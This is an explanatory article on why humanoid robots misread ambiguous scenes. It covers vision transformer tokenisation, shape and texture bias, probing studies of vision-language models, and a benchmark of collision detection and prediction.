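# Humanoid robots in ambiguous scenes: why they misread what they see, what harm follows, and how to test for it

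## What does a humanoid robot have to notice, and what makes a scene ambiguous?

A humanoid robot is a machine with roughly the body plan of a person, though the exact definition is partly a matter of taste. In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) require a torso, a head and neck that carry sensors, two arms that can work together, hands that can turn an object within the grip, and two legs. They also accept machines on wheels or a fixed base, provided that anyone reporting results from those machines states how far the results carry over. The human shape is practical because doors, stairs, shelves and tools fit a human body, so the robot can use them without anyone rebuilding the room. It also means the robot works in rooms with people, who leave objects lying about and sometimes kneel behind them.

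There are still few humanoid robots. About five million industrial robots were at work worldwide in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in Salvador (2026), *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Makers shipped just over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to a Counterpoint Research count in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Shops, theme parks and other public places accounted for most of the growth. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, with 13% going to manufacturing and 5%, or about 1,100 robots, to warehousing and logistics. Shipment figures don't show how many of these robots do useful work, or how many do it without human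 supervision.

In the best-documented factory job so far, Figure, a Californian company, ran its Figure 02 robot for ten months in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding over some 1,250 hours. Salvador notes that BMW put up extra safety barriers for the pilot. If the barriers keep passers-by out, the robot doesn't have to work out whether something moving on its side is one.

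In September 2026, Figure reported testing its newer model, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes around San Francisco where it had collected no data beforehand. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. They completed 56% of the trials, or 237 out of 420 according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A comparison model that had the same training on the three chores, but had not first learned from Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, completed 9%.

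The marking was strict. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robots had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, got no credit for half-finished work, and failed the trial if a human had to intervene even once for safety. On the other hand, they had practised these chores elsewhere, so only the rooms and objects were new to them. A success rate of 56% is a large gain from 9%, but it would still be unacceptable from a human cleaner. It also doesn't separate fumbling a towel from overlooking a toy, so it can't measure how well the robot reads a room. 1X, a competitor that takes orders for a home humanoid named NEO, plans to let owners book a remote human expert for unfamiliar or complicated tasks, which suggests that the company doesn't fully trust the robot to handle strange situations alone.

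### Perceiving, understanding, anticipating

A humanoid robot carrying a box through a stockroom might approach a worker crouched beside a stack of cartons. The cartons hide half of his body, and his overalls are the same brown as the cardboard. The robot can walk close past the brown shape if it is all carton, but if part of it is a man, he may stand up into the robot's path.

The robot needs situational awareness here. (In AI safety, the term also means a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, which is a different subject.) Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied how pilots and other operators keep track of what is happening, divided it into three levels: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means for the task, and anticipating what happens next. Human-factors researchers developed the idea for people, and Liu and colleagues apply it to humanoids as one layer of a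 framework with four "pillars": physical, cognitive, social and ethical. They put sensing under the physical pillar and situational awareness under the cognitive one. This separation is useful because a camera can record the worker's sleeve in detail without the robot's software treating the sleeve as part of a person.

At the level of perception, the robot has to distinguish the man from the cartons. Liu and colleagues would test this by measuring recall, the share of people present that the robot detects, and precision, the share of its detections that are real. The two trade off. A robot that stops for every brown shape will avoid hitting the worker, but it will raise so many false alarms that it never delivers the box.

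To understand a scene, a robot has to recognize the roles of the people and objects in it and how they relate to each other. A man crouching at the edge of the aisle affects the robot's route, but he wouldn't if he were behind a glass partition. Liu and colleagues judge understanding by whether the robot's interpretation is correct and whether it is grounded, meaning tied to the right thing at its present place in the image. If the robot correctly concludes that a person is present but mistakes a coat on a hook for that person, its interpretation is not grounded and is not useful.

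Anticipation covers what the man will do in the next few seconds and what the robot's own movement will do to him. These forecasts need to be calibrated, so that when the robot puts the chance of a crouching person standing up at 30%, the person stands up about 30% of the time. They also need to stay reliable far enough ahead to be useful, and a humanoid has to look further ahead than a wheeled cart, which can cut its motors and stay where it is. A humanoid carrying a box in mid-stride has to keep balancing, and if it loses power it falls, possibly onto the person it was trying not to hurt.

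An error at one level carries into the levels above it. Liu and colleagues give the example of DART, a NASA spacecraft that failed to keep accurate navigation data while approaching another satellite autonomously in 2005, and collided with it. Planning the approach well can't make up for being wrong about where you are. But a robot can perceive everything in the stockroom correctly and still misjudge what the man is about to do.

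The framework is a design proposal with little evidence on awareness. Liu and colleagues run only one experiment with it, on the timing of reaching movements, and they themselves call for rigorous benchmarks of awareness in AI models.

### Five kinds of ambiguity

A scene is ambiguous when the visible evidence fits two or more readings that call for different actions. A robot doesn't need to tell a carton from a plastic crate if it would walk around either in the same way, but it does need to tell a carton from a man. Because ambiguity depends on the task as well as the picture, the same camera frame can be harmless for a robot that is standing still and dangerous for one that is about to take a step.

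It helps to sort the cases by what it would take to settle them, which gives five kinds.

The simplest source of ambiguity is hidden evidence, where the image doesn't show what would decide the question. Cartons cover the worker's legs and most of his back. The robot also blocks some of its own view, since the box in its arms hides the floor just ahead. Liu and colleagues regard blocked views as inevitable whenever hands work close to an object. Glare, fog and dust obscure the whole image, so they want sensors to detect their own degradation early enough for the robot to stop safely. The general term for sensors not revealing the full state of the world is partial observability. A second look from another position is often enough to settle the question. Liu and colleagues recommend a neck that can both turn and tilt, so that the robot can look around an obstacle without swinging its whole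 body. But they warn that many current manipulation methods are highly sensitive to viewpoint and often fail when the camera leaves the angles found in the training data. The head movement that uncovers the worker may therefore also disrupt the robot's handling of the box.

An image can be ambiguous even when nothing is hidden, because it fits two readings equally well. The fold of a brown sleeve can look like the crushed corner of a carton, a dark mat like a hole in the floor, and a shop-window mannequin like a customer standing still. The mannequin example matters because shops are among the places driving the growth in shipments. The robot can move its head to get a second view, but that view may fit the same two readings. Waiting to see whether the shape moves gives better evidence, although a person reading a small label can keep still for a long time.

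The meaning of a scene can also depend on context. The robot may locate the worker precisely but be unable to determine whether he is checking stock or has sunk down because he feels faint. It should keep its distance in the first case and help him in the second. In a home, a person lying on the living-room floor may be exercising or may have fallen. To distinguish such cases, the robot would need information about what happened a minute ago or what usually happens in that room, which a sharper camera would not provide.

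A fourth kind of ambiguity arises when sources disagree. A humanoid has more sources than most machines: cameras, microphones, touch sensors in the fingers, and proprioception, the sensing of its own joint positions and posture. It may also have a map or a stock database. In the stockroom, the microphones could pick up a voice from a spot where the image suggests cartons, or from an aisle that the warehouse system lists as empty of staff. Liu and colleagues point out that a robot can keep several partly redundant senses and weight them according to conditions. That is sensible, but someone has to set or train the weights, and weights that are right on average can still make the robot discount the one sensor that is correct.

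Finally, an instruction can fit several objects. A robot facing two stacks can't tell from "Put it with the others" which stack is meant. Figure's *Helix*, the company's account of the first model in the series, describes a robot that was told to "pick up the desert item" and reached for a toy cactus. If a toy camel had been next to the cactus, the command would have fit both. Looking more closely wouldn't have shown the robot which one was meant, but it could have found out in seconds by asking. Liu and colleagues say that a humanoid should assess whether it has enough information to act, and then proceed, slow down or ask for clarification.

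Real scenes mix these kinds of ambiguity. In the stockroom, some of the evidence is hidden and what the robot can see has more than one plausible reading. If it resolves both problems and finds a man, it still has to work out what he is doing there. The remedies are not interchangeable, so a robot that can only look again, or only ask, can handle only some of these situations.

### From camera to motor

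We need a few terms to follow an image through a robot and see where it can be misread. A policy is the learned rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does. Engineers can train a policy to imitate recorded demonstrations, or they can use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, usually in simulation, and a numerical reward strengthens the ones that work. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and outputs text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

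GR00T N1.7, an open VLA with three billion parameters from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is a useful example because the company publishes its components. The robot's camera captures a colour frame of the stockroom. A vision transformer named SigLIP 2 divides the frame into small square patches and turns each into a token, which is a list of numbers. These tokens and the instruction, such as "take the box to the loading bay", go to a VLM named Cosmos-Reason2-2B. The VLM breaks the task into steps and outputs more tokens that encode what to do at a high level.

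In GR00T N1.7, an action module then turns the VLM's output and the current state of the robot's body into a sequence of movement commands. The module is a 32-layer diffusion transformer, a network that starts from random noise and refines it in steps until it has the commands. NVIDIA trained the whole model on about 32,000 hours of real recordings and 8,000 hours of simulated ones.

A whole-body controller keeps the robot upright while it carries out those commands. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes one in unusual detail. It is a small network with ten million parameters, compared with seven billion for the VLM in the first Helix. Figure trained it in over 200,000 parallel simulated environments, using more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and reinforcement learning. It replaced about 109,000 lines of hand-written code.

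The stages run at very different speeds. In the first Helix, the VLM ran 7 to 9 times a second and the action module 200 times. In NVIDIA's first GR00T model, from 2025, the VLM ran 10 times a second and the action module 120 times. Figure's whole-body controller runs 1,000 times a second.

| Stage | What it produces | Rough rate per second |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour frames | Commonly about 30 |
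| Vision transformer | Tokens, one list of numbers per patch | 7–10, in step with the language model |
| Language model | Numbers that encode what to do | 7–10 |
| Action module | Movement commands or joint targets | 120–200 |
| Whole-body controller | Motor commands that also keep balance | 1,000 |

So at the first Helix's rates, a robot walking at one metre per second covers 11 to 14 centimetres between one reading of the scene and the next. In that time, the action module issues more than twenty sets of targets based on the older reading. Figure allows for this by building the same delay into training. The delay is tolerable in the stockroom, since a man takes around a second to stand up. Misreading the scene is a greater problem, and frequent readings do not prevent it. If the language model mistakes the brown shape for cartons, it can repeat the mistake eight times a second until the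 robot reaches the man.

Later stages have limited ability to correct the VLM's mistakes. The whole-body controller in Helix 02 receives joint positions and body motion but no images, so it will move the robot smoothly and in balance towards whatever target the stage above it sets. The action modules in the two designs differ in what they receive. Helix's receives camera images directly, so it could in principle react to a worker the VLM had overlooked, although it was trained to produce movements, not to name what it sees. The one in GR00T N1.7 receives information about the robot's surroundings only through the VLM.

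None of these stages has to produce a statement such as "person, two metres ahead, crouching". In the first Helix, the VLM passes everything it extracts from the scene to the action module as a single list of numbers. That list may contain all three of Endsley's levels, and Liu and colleagues accept that a single large model can provide them implicitly, without a separate part for each. But an engineer who wants to know whether the robot missed the man, or saw him and misjudged him, has no obvious place to look. Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) reports that Helix 02 was built on a ready-made VLM, while Helix 2.5 was trained from random weights on Figure's recordings of human behaviour. What researchers learn about ordinary VLMs may therefore apply to Helix 2.5 only in part.

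## What does a vision transformer lose when it turns a picture into tokens?

The robot's language model receives the image of the worker crouching among the cartons only as tokens. If the vision transformer drops the evidence that he is there, no later stage that works from those tokens can recover it. Part of the loss can be calculated from pixel counts. The rest depends on what the network has learned to keep, and researchers disagree about how large that part is.

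### From pixels to tokens

Software resizes the camera frame before the transformer processes it. Many vision transformers take square images 224 pixels wide, while a robot's camera might record 1,280 by 720. Squeezing the whole width into 224 pixels loses fine detail. For the CLIP family, a group of image encoders trained to match pictures with captions, software usually scales the shorter side to 224 pixels and cuts a square from the middle, as *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes. This keeps more detail but discards 44% of the width of a 1,280 by 720 frame, along with anyone standing near the left or right edge.

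The transformer then cuts the square into patches. DINOv2-B/14, a model trained on unlabeled images, uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025, *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*). An image 224 pixels on each side therefore becomes a 16-by-16 grid of 256 patches.

Each patch consists of 588 numbers, three colour values for each of its 196 pixels. The network multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a token, which in a model of this size is a list of 768 numbers. The token is longer than the patch, so this step doesn't have to lose anything, but the content is hard to read at this point. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. Straight after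 this step, the probes named the objects in a picture correctly only 13–32% of the time. In later layers they reached 96–99% on the easier pictures.

Attention on its own treats the tokens as an unordered set, so the network also adds a code for each patch's position. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that in the early layers these codes become features that respond to a particular row, column or single patch, and that together cover the whole image.

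Next comes attention, which lets each token take in information from the others:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, and their rows are called queries, keys and values. The network produces them by multiplying the tokens by three learned matrices. QKᵀ is the table of dot products between every query and every key, with 65,536 entries for 256 tokens. A large entry means that one token's query fits another token's key. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, stops the scores from growing as keys get longer. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, which gives positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of all the values.

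This lets the token for a patch of brown sleeve draw on a patch of hand anywhere else in the image. The network repeats this in successive layers, with several sets of Q, K and V in parallel. But a token that draws evenly on 256 patches takes only 0.4% from each, so the hand will have little influence unless the network has learned to match the sleeve to it.

A bright spot over the worker on a map of the attention weights is weak evidence that he influenced what the robot did. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews experiments on language tasks in which researchers moved the attention to entirely different words and the output hardly changed.

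### How many pixels does a hand get?

Suppose the camera has a 90-degree field of view and the software resizes the full width of the image to 224 pixels. At a distance of 3 metres, the camera takes in a strip 2 × 3 × tan 45° = 6 metres wide, or about 37 pixels per metre. A hand 0.1 metres wide covers about 4 pixels, a quarter of a patch's width. The rest of the patch shows whatever is beside the hand, and a single token represents both. In the original frame, which was 1,280 pixels wide, the hand was about 21 pixels across, so resizing removed most of the detail.

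| Image width in pixels | Tokens | Width of the hand in pixels | Width of the hand in patches | Entries in each attention table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 256 | 3.7 | 0.27 | 65,536 |
| 448 | 1,024 | 7.5 | 0.53 | about 1 million |
| 896 | 4,096 | 14.9 | 1.07 | about 17 million |

Doubling the resolution makes the hand half a patch wide, but it also produces four times as many tokens and sixteen times as many comparisons between them. That is a lot of computation for a robot that has to read the scene several times a second. Walking from 3 metres away to 1.5 metres enlarges the hand in the image by the same amount without extra computation, but it brings the robot closer to what may be a person.

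More pixels don't reliably make a model more accurate, either. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares CLIP models on corrupted images from six areas of application. Models with higher input resolution were less robust in all six areas, and smaller patches helped in only some. Resizing can blur a hand so much that a robot can't recognise it, but the robot may also fail to recognise a hand that is sharp.

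### When edges fall between patches

The patch grid can hide an edge even in a sharp picture. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) drew square grids, usually six cells by six, filled each cell with one of eight plain colours, and asked VLMs how many cells ran along a side. People can answer at a glance. The VLMs did reasonably well at most cell sizes and badly at a few. With Qwen3-VL 30B, an open model that uses 16-pixel patches, accuracy dropped sharply when the cells were 48, 64 or 80 pixels wide, all multiples of 16.

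At those sizes, every cell edge lines up with a patch edge, so each patch contains one flat colour and no token contains an edge. When the cells are a few pixels wider, many patches straddle a cell edge, and their tokens carry the contrast that the model needs for counting. The drops occur whenever D = kP, where D is the width of a cell after resizing, P is the width of a patch and k is any whole number. Hu and colleagues call this patch-size matching.

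The edge hasn't quite vanished from the data, since a red token next to a blue one still implies a boundary. But the model now has to infer the boundary by comparing neighbours, and it evidently often fails to. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes something similar inside a network that was looking at ordinary photographs. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, and it responds only when the corner sits neatly within the patch grid. When the grid splits the same corner across several patches, the feature stays silent. (Here alignment helps, because the corner fits inside a patch, whereas the cell edges in the counting test fall outside all of them.)

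The effect should be much weaker in natural scenes. Each cell of the grid is a single flat colour, so a patch without an edge contains no other clue. A real carton has creases, shading and print, and its slightly crooked or tilted outline crosses patches at many points even if part of it follows a patch boundary. A walking robot's camera also moves constantly, which would break up any alignment within a frame or two. Hu and colleagues tested no natural scenes, and they tuned the number of colours to eight, which makes the drop easy to see. With too many colours, the model could count the distinct colours along a row without using the edges, and with too few, its answers were no better than guesses at every cell size. If the effect matters for a humanoid at all, it is probably when the robot stands still and faces something regular, such as shelving, floor tiles or a flight of steps.

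### Shape and texture

A network can recognise an elephant by its outline or by its skin. For years, the standard way to test which one it used was to paint one object's texture onto another's shape and see how the network classified the result. Convolutional networks, the older standard design that slides small filters across the image, mostly classified these pictures by texture, while people classified them by shape. This made texture bias look like a basic defect of machine vision.

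The test is a poor one. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point to pictures such as a keyboard painted in elephant skin, in which the keyboard is impossible to make out. Convolutional networks that were free to give any label named the shape in only 4% of these pictures and the texture in 21%, so the test largely compares failures to recognize shape with failures to recognize texture. Its score is also a ratio, so a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues built cleaner images, two families of large vision transformers, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, consistently relied more on shape than on texture.

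Doshi and colleagues tested models without setting one cue against another. They generated pairs of pictures from the same sixteen square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it names the object in both pictures correctly, which it can't do from the pieces alone. Guessing scores less than 2%. Among the 86 models tested, a vision transformer trained on ordinary labelled photographs got 23.6% of the pairs right. A SigLIP transformer of the same size, trained on captioned pictures, got 77.8%, although the two were almost equally good at naming objects in normal photographs. SigLIP 2, the encoder in GR00T N1.7, belongs to the group with the highest scores.

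To find the mechanism, they restricted each patch's attention in DINOv2's middle layers to patches no more than two steps away, and the score collapsed. When they blocked only the nearby patches, the score barely changed. So the model does recognise arrangement by relating distant parts of the image, as attention is meant to allow.

*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports an apparently opposite result for complete VLMs. LLaVA-NEXT, an open model, correctly named 67.5% of objects in ordinary photographs, 52.4% when the researchers reduced the photographs to line drawings of their edges, and 65.2% when they cut the photographs up and shuffled the pieces. The researchers conclude that VLMs rely more on texture than on shape.

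Both findings can hold, because the anagrams test whether a model can use arrangement when it has no other cues, while the shuffled photographs test whether it needs arrangement when other cues remain. A model that can recognise an elephant from either its outline or its skin will do well on both. Shuffled pieces also still contain small shapes such as an ear or a boot, and an edge drawing removes colour and shading as well as texture, so I would read the VLM result as evidence of reliance on local appearance, which is a weaker claim than reliance on texture.

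*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that the wording of a prompt can also push a VLM towards shape or texture, though only within limits.

The man in the stockroom is hard to recognise on either account, because neither his colouring nor his outline sets him apart from the cartons. The best remaining clue may be a small shape such as a hand or a boot, but small details are the first to disappear at low resolution.

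### Figure and ground

A robot can avoid an obstacle without naming it if it can tell where the obstacle ends and the background begins. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 vision transformers by training probes on ordinary photographs to label each patch as object or background, then filling both regions with random textures and colours. The probes still worked well for most models, so the separation can't depend on texture alone. The models were more likely to treat a region as an object if the background surrounded it or if it bulged outwards. Symmetry made no clear difference.

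This is encouraging, but it may not hold in cluttered rooms. The researchers left out every patch that contained both object and background, and a distant hand falls in such a patch. Also, a man behind cartons is not surrounded by background, so one of the strongest cues is missing.

Telling which of two objects is in front seems to be harder. Gavrikov and colleagues overlapped photographs of two different objects, added a drop shadow, and asked which of sixteen labels best described the image. People chose the front object 59.5% of the time, and VLMs chose it 51.5–56.5% of the time. Either object was an acceptable answer, so the VLMs' small preference isn't an error. But when explicitly asked for the front object, the four VLMs tested chose it only 55–76% of the time, though they were almost perfect when asked for the left or right half of a picture.

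The same experiments measured how evenly VLMs divide their probability when a picture supports two answers. The measure is 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities of the two answers, so an even split scores 1 and complete certainty scores 0. On photographs with a conflicting word printed across them, Gemma-4-12B averaged 0.04, equivalent to a split of 98 to 2, and InternVL3.5-8B averaged 0.33, or about 83 to 17. Larger models were not consistently more even. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer gives a robot little help in noticing that a brown shape could be either a carton or a man.

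Warehouses are full of printed words, which can mislead a small VLM about what it sees. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, chose the pictured object over the printed word only 29.4% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the 27-billion-parameter version. The VLM in GR00T N1.7 has about two billion parameters, which is closer to the smaller model.

### The middle of the picture and the background

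Photographers usually put the subject in the middle, and encoders trained on their pictures are less accurate when an object is elsewhere. Chew and colleagues showed 17 models of the CLIP family photographs of two objects, such as a pot and a chair, and had them choose one of four descriptions. The best-known version, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, was right 94.2% of the time when the smaller object was near the centre and 76.7% when it was to one side or underneath. SigLIP fell from 97.1% to 69.6%, and OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 from 65.7% to 10.5%. The models showed the same tendency on synthetic images that held the object's size constant. Raising the resolution of one model from 224 to 336 pixels slightly lowered its accuracy away from the centre.

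The problem arises because many CLIP models summarise the whole image in one extra token, which in the last layer draws mainly on the middle of the picture. The patch tokens still encode the pot, so a robot whose VLM receives them directly may avoid the problem. However, VLMs have position biases of their own. Given two photographs side by side, Gemma-4-12B chose the left one 72% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

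Background can help or mislead. Chandhok and colleagues found that LLaVA-NEXT's accuracy rose from 67.5% to 72.3% when they replaced everything around the object with black. When they instead blacked out the object, leaving only its silhouette, InstructBLIP, another open VLM, still named 41.7% of the objects against the original background, but only 19.4% against plain white. So when an object is hard to make out, the model relies on the surroundings to name it. That is sensible on average, but in a stockroom it can lead the model to mistake an unclear object for another carton.

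### Between the image encoder and the answer

A VLM can also have the right information in its tokens and still give the wrong answer. Chandhok and colleagues trained probes on the output of the image encoder, and again after the projection that passes it to the language model, then compared them with the VLM's written answers. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5 with seven billion parameters:

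| Task | Probe on the encoder | Probe after the projection | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming common objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 90.2% |
| Naming dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 19.9% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |

For dog breeds, nearly all the loss occurs after the projection. The researchers attribute this to the training data, only 0.17% of which concerned dog breeds. For spatial relations, by contrast, the encoder is weak and the language model partly compensates. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they were trained on each task and the VLM was not.

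In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a VLM's image tokens contain evidence for the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. They asked two small VLMs about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. The evidence was there for an estimated 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors (lower bound 77.5%) and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's (lower bound 61.0%). But their probe was given a box that annotators had drawn around the object, while the VLM had to find the object itself, as a robot would have to find a half-hidden man.

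Other studies place the loss at different points. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that the projection changes 40–60% of an image's nearest neighbours, the images whose representations are most similar to its own. The model's answers also tended to go wrong on the patches that lost the most in the projection. This is compatible with Chandhok and colleagues' finding that probes lost little at the same point, because a projection can change which images resemble each other and still let a trained probe identify the category. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) finds a later loss. Information about which pixels belong to which object builds up through the first two-thirds of the language model and then drops steeply.

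Some errors seem to arise when a model has to put a quantity into words. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs how steeply a textured surface slanted. The answers clustered at a few angles, such as 0 and 45 degrees, almost regardless of the true slant. The researchers suspect that the models encode the slant but can't express it in fine steps. A VLA might do better because it doesn't need to give a written answer.

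All of this evidence comes from probes, whose results need careful interpretation. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cautions that a probe's accuracy means little without a control task, and that differences between layers do not measure how much information was lost. Chandhok and colleagues ran such a control, using shuffled labels. Even so, a successful probe shows only that the information was available, and the network may never have used it.

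### Would a convolutional network do better?

The trouble with edges between patches does come from how the transformer cuts up an image. A convolutional network's filters usually overlap, so an edge at the border of one filter's window falls inside another's. A designer can remedy the problem without giving up attention by putting a few convolutional layers in front of the transformer, which Hu and colleagues also suggest.

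Most of the other faults seem to come from training. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they broke up small shapes by shuffling the picture in a six-by-six grid. On the shuffled pictures, people kept 76%, and the same network with a modern training recipe kept 62%. The anagram scores of 23.6% and 77.8% also came from two transformers of the same size with different training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that adding language to the training moved image encoders from texture towards shape.

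Architecture still makes some difference. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) recounts that convolutional networks do better with little training data, because they are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, while transformers tend to overtake them when data is plentiful. Among CLIP models, the transformers also coped better with corrupted images than the convolutional versions did. But a transformer did worse than a convolutional network on the images in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which were altered to remove the texture but kept some of the edges. It kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its normal accuracy than the convolutional network did, although a transformer that favours shape should have read these images better.

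Neither design is safe against deliberate deception. Adversarial patches are printable patterns designed to fool an image classifier. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) took a method for making these patches from work on convolutional networks and applied it to four vision transformers trained to recognize whether a picture contains people. With the patches in place, the models missed between 40.04% and 99.97% of the people. Of two otherwise similar transformers, the one trained on the larger set of photographs missed 40% and the other 66%. The researchers added the patches digitally, at 30–60% of the image's size, so some may have covered the person, and the figures don't show what effect a printed shirt would have in a real stockroom.

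## Can the models tell when a scene is dangerous?

A model may correctly name the worker, the cartons and the shelving and still not warn that the robot's elbow is about to hit the shelf. To judge danger, it also has to work out where the robot's body is relative to them, how everything is moving, and who could get hurt. These judgements belong to Endsley's levels of understanding and anticipation, and a test of whether a model can identify what is in a picture doesn't measure them.

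VLMs aren't fully reliable at perception either. *HumanSightBench* (2026) uses 2,876 short questions, in areas from reading text to tracking objects, and reports consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people do easily. Some of these errors may occur because a vision transformer loses detail when it cuts an image into patches.

### Is the robot about to hit something?

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests whether a VLM can tell that the robot's body is touching something or soon will be. Its benchmark, TouchSafeBench, contains 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot shares furnished rooms with a moving human figure. In half of the episodes the robot follows the person, and in the other half both move objects. The simulator records every contact, so nobody has to judge from the pictures whether the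 robot touched a wall.

The robot is a Spot, a four-legged machine about a metre long and half a metre tall. It carries a camera on its gripper, about 30 centimetres above the floor.

The researchers drew 450 short clips from these episodes for each of two tasks. Each clip shows three moments from one or more cameras. The first task is to identify whether the robot is currently moving safely, touching its surroundings, or touching the person. The second is to predict whether it is about to collide with its surroundings, with the person, or with neither. For the surroundings, "about to" means within roughly a second. For people, the frames come from 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before contact, which may be too late for a humanoid in mid-stride to stop.

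Each answer is correct for 150 of the 450 clips, so guessing scores about a third. The safe clips include near misses, in which the robot comes within 1.5 metres of the person without touching anything. A model therefore can't score well by raising the alarm whenever someone is close.

The main measure is Macro-F1. For each of the three answers, the researchers combine precision (how often the model is right when it gives that answer) and recall (how many of the clips of that kind it finds):

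F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 scores, so a model can't make up for missing collisions by doing well on safe clips. A model that always answered "safe" would be right a third of the time, but its F1 would be 50% on safe clips and zero on both kinds of collision, giving a Macro-F1 of 17%.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google trained for spatial and physical reasoning in robotics. GPT-5.5 was the best model at identifying what is happening now, with 56% against a human expert's 74%. GPT-5.5 averaged 53% on safe clips, 43% on contact with the surroundings and 73% on contact with the person. On warnings, the best model reached 51% and the expert 75%.

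The 56%, 74% and 75% scores come from clips with four camera views, two of them overhead. With only the gripper camera and a camera on the person's head, GPT-5.5 scored 51% on present contact and the expert 58%. Much of the expert's lead therefore depended on the two extra views, which a working robot usually wouldn't have. It usually wouldn't have the head camera either, unless the people around it agreed to wear one. The study also tested only one expert, who saw the two sets of cameras in a fixed order, so practice may explain part of the expert's higher score with four views.

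The averages across models and types of image show where the errors lie:

| What the clip shows | Accuracy when asked what is happening now | Accuracy when asked what is about to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with no close encounter | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| A near miss with the person | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| A collision with the person | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| A collision with the surroundings | 0.21 | 0.34 |

An accuracy of 0.21 is worse than guessing. The models tended to answer "safe" when asked about present contact, but when asked about the next second, they predicted a collision in more than half of the clips where none followed. The researchers selected near misses by the same rule for both tasks, so most of the difference came from the question, since it is easier to see that two bodies are not touching than to predict that they will not touch.

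The 0.21 makes the models look worse than they are. With two cameras, the expert's F1 on contact with the surroundings was only 34%, about the same as GPT-5.5's 35%. This contact is hard to see because neither camera shows the whole robot and a light touch leaves no visible trace. Of the 150 clips, 22 also contain contact with the person, but the scoring counts "person" as a wrong answer for them. A real robot could also detect many of these contacts through its joints or touch sensors, whose readings the models didn't receive. Those readings can't warn the robot before contact, so the models' weak results on that task are more worrying.

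### Why depth images didn't reliably help

Wang and colleagues tried nine combinations of colour images and depth images, which record how far away each point is instead of its colour. Replacing colour images with depth images lowered GPT-5.5's score on present contact from 51% to 38%, or to 32% when the depth images used different colours for different distances. Adding depth to the colour images made almost no difference, even though distance seems to be what a model needs to foresee a collision.

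Coloured depth may have helped with warnings, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5.5's score rose from 41% to 46% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 48% to 51%, but each score is uncertain by about five points.

A depth image measures distance from the camera, but a collision depends on distance from the robot's body. Spot's gripper camera may show open floor while a hind leg scrapes a table. To warn of a collision, a model has to combine the depth image with the camera's position on the body, how far the body extends and the distance that counts as contact. The prompt gave Spot's size and described where the camera was, but left the model to do the geometry. The images also store distances of up to 10 metres in 255 steps of about 4 centimetres each, which is too coarse to separate touching from nearly touching.

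An ordinary program could calculate the gap from a depth image and the robot's joint positions without a language model. Wang and colleagues leave a comparison with such programs to future work. That comparison would show how much of the task needs a VLM.

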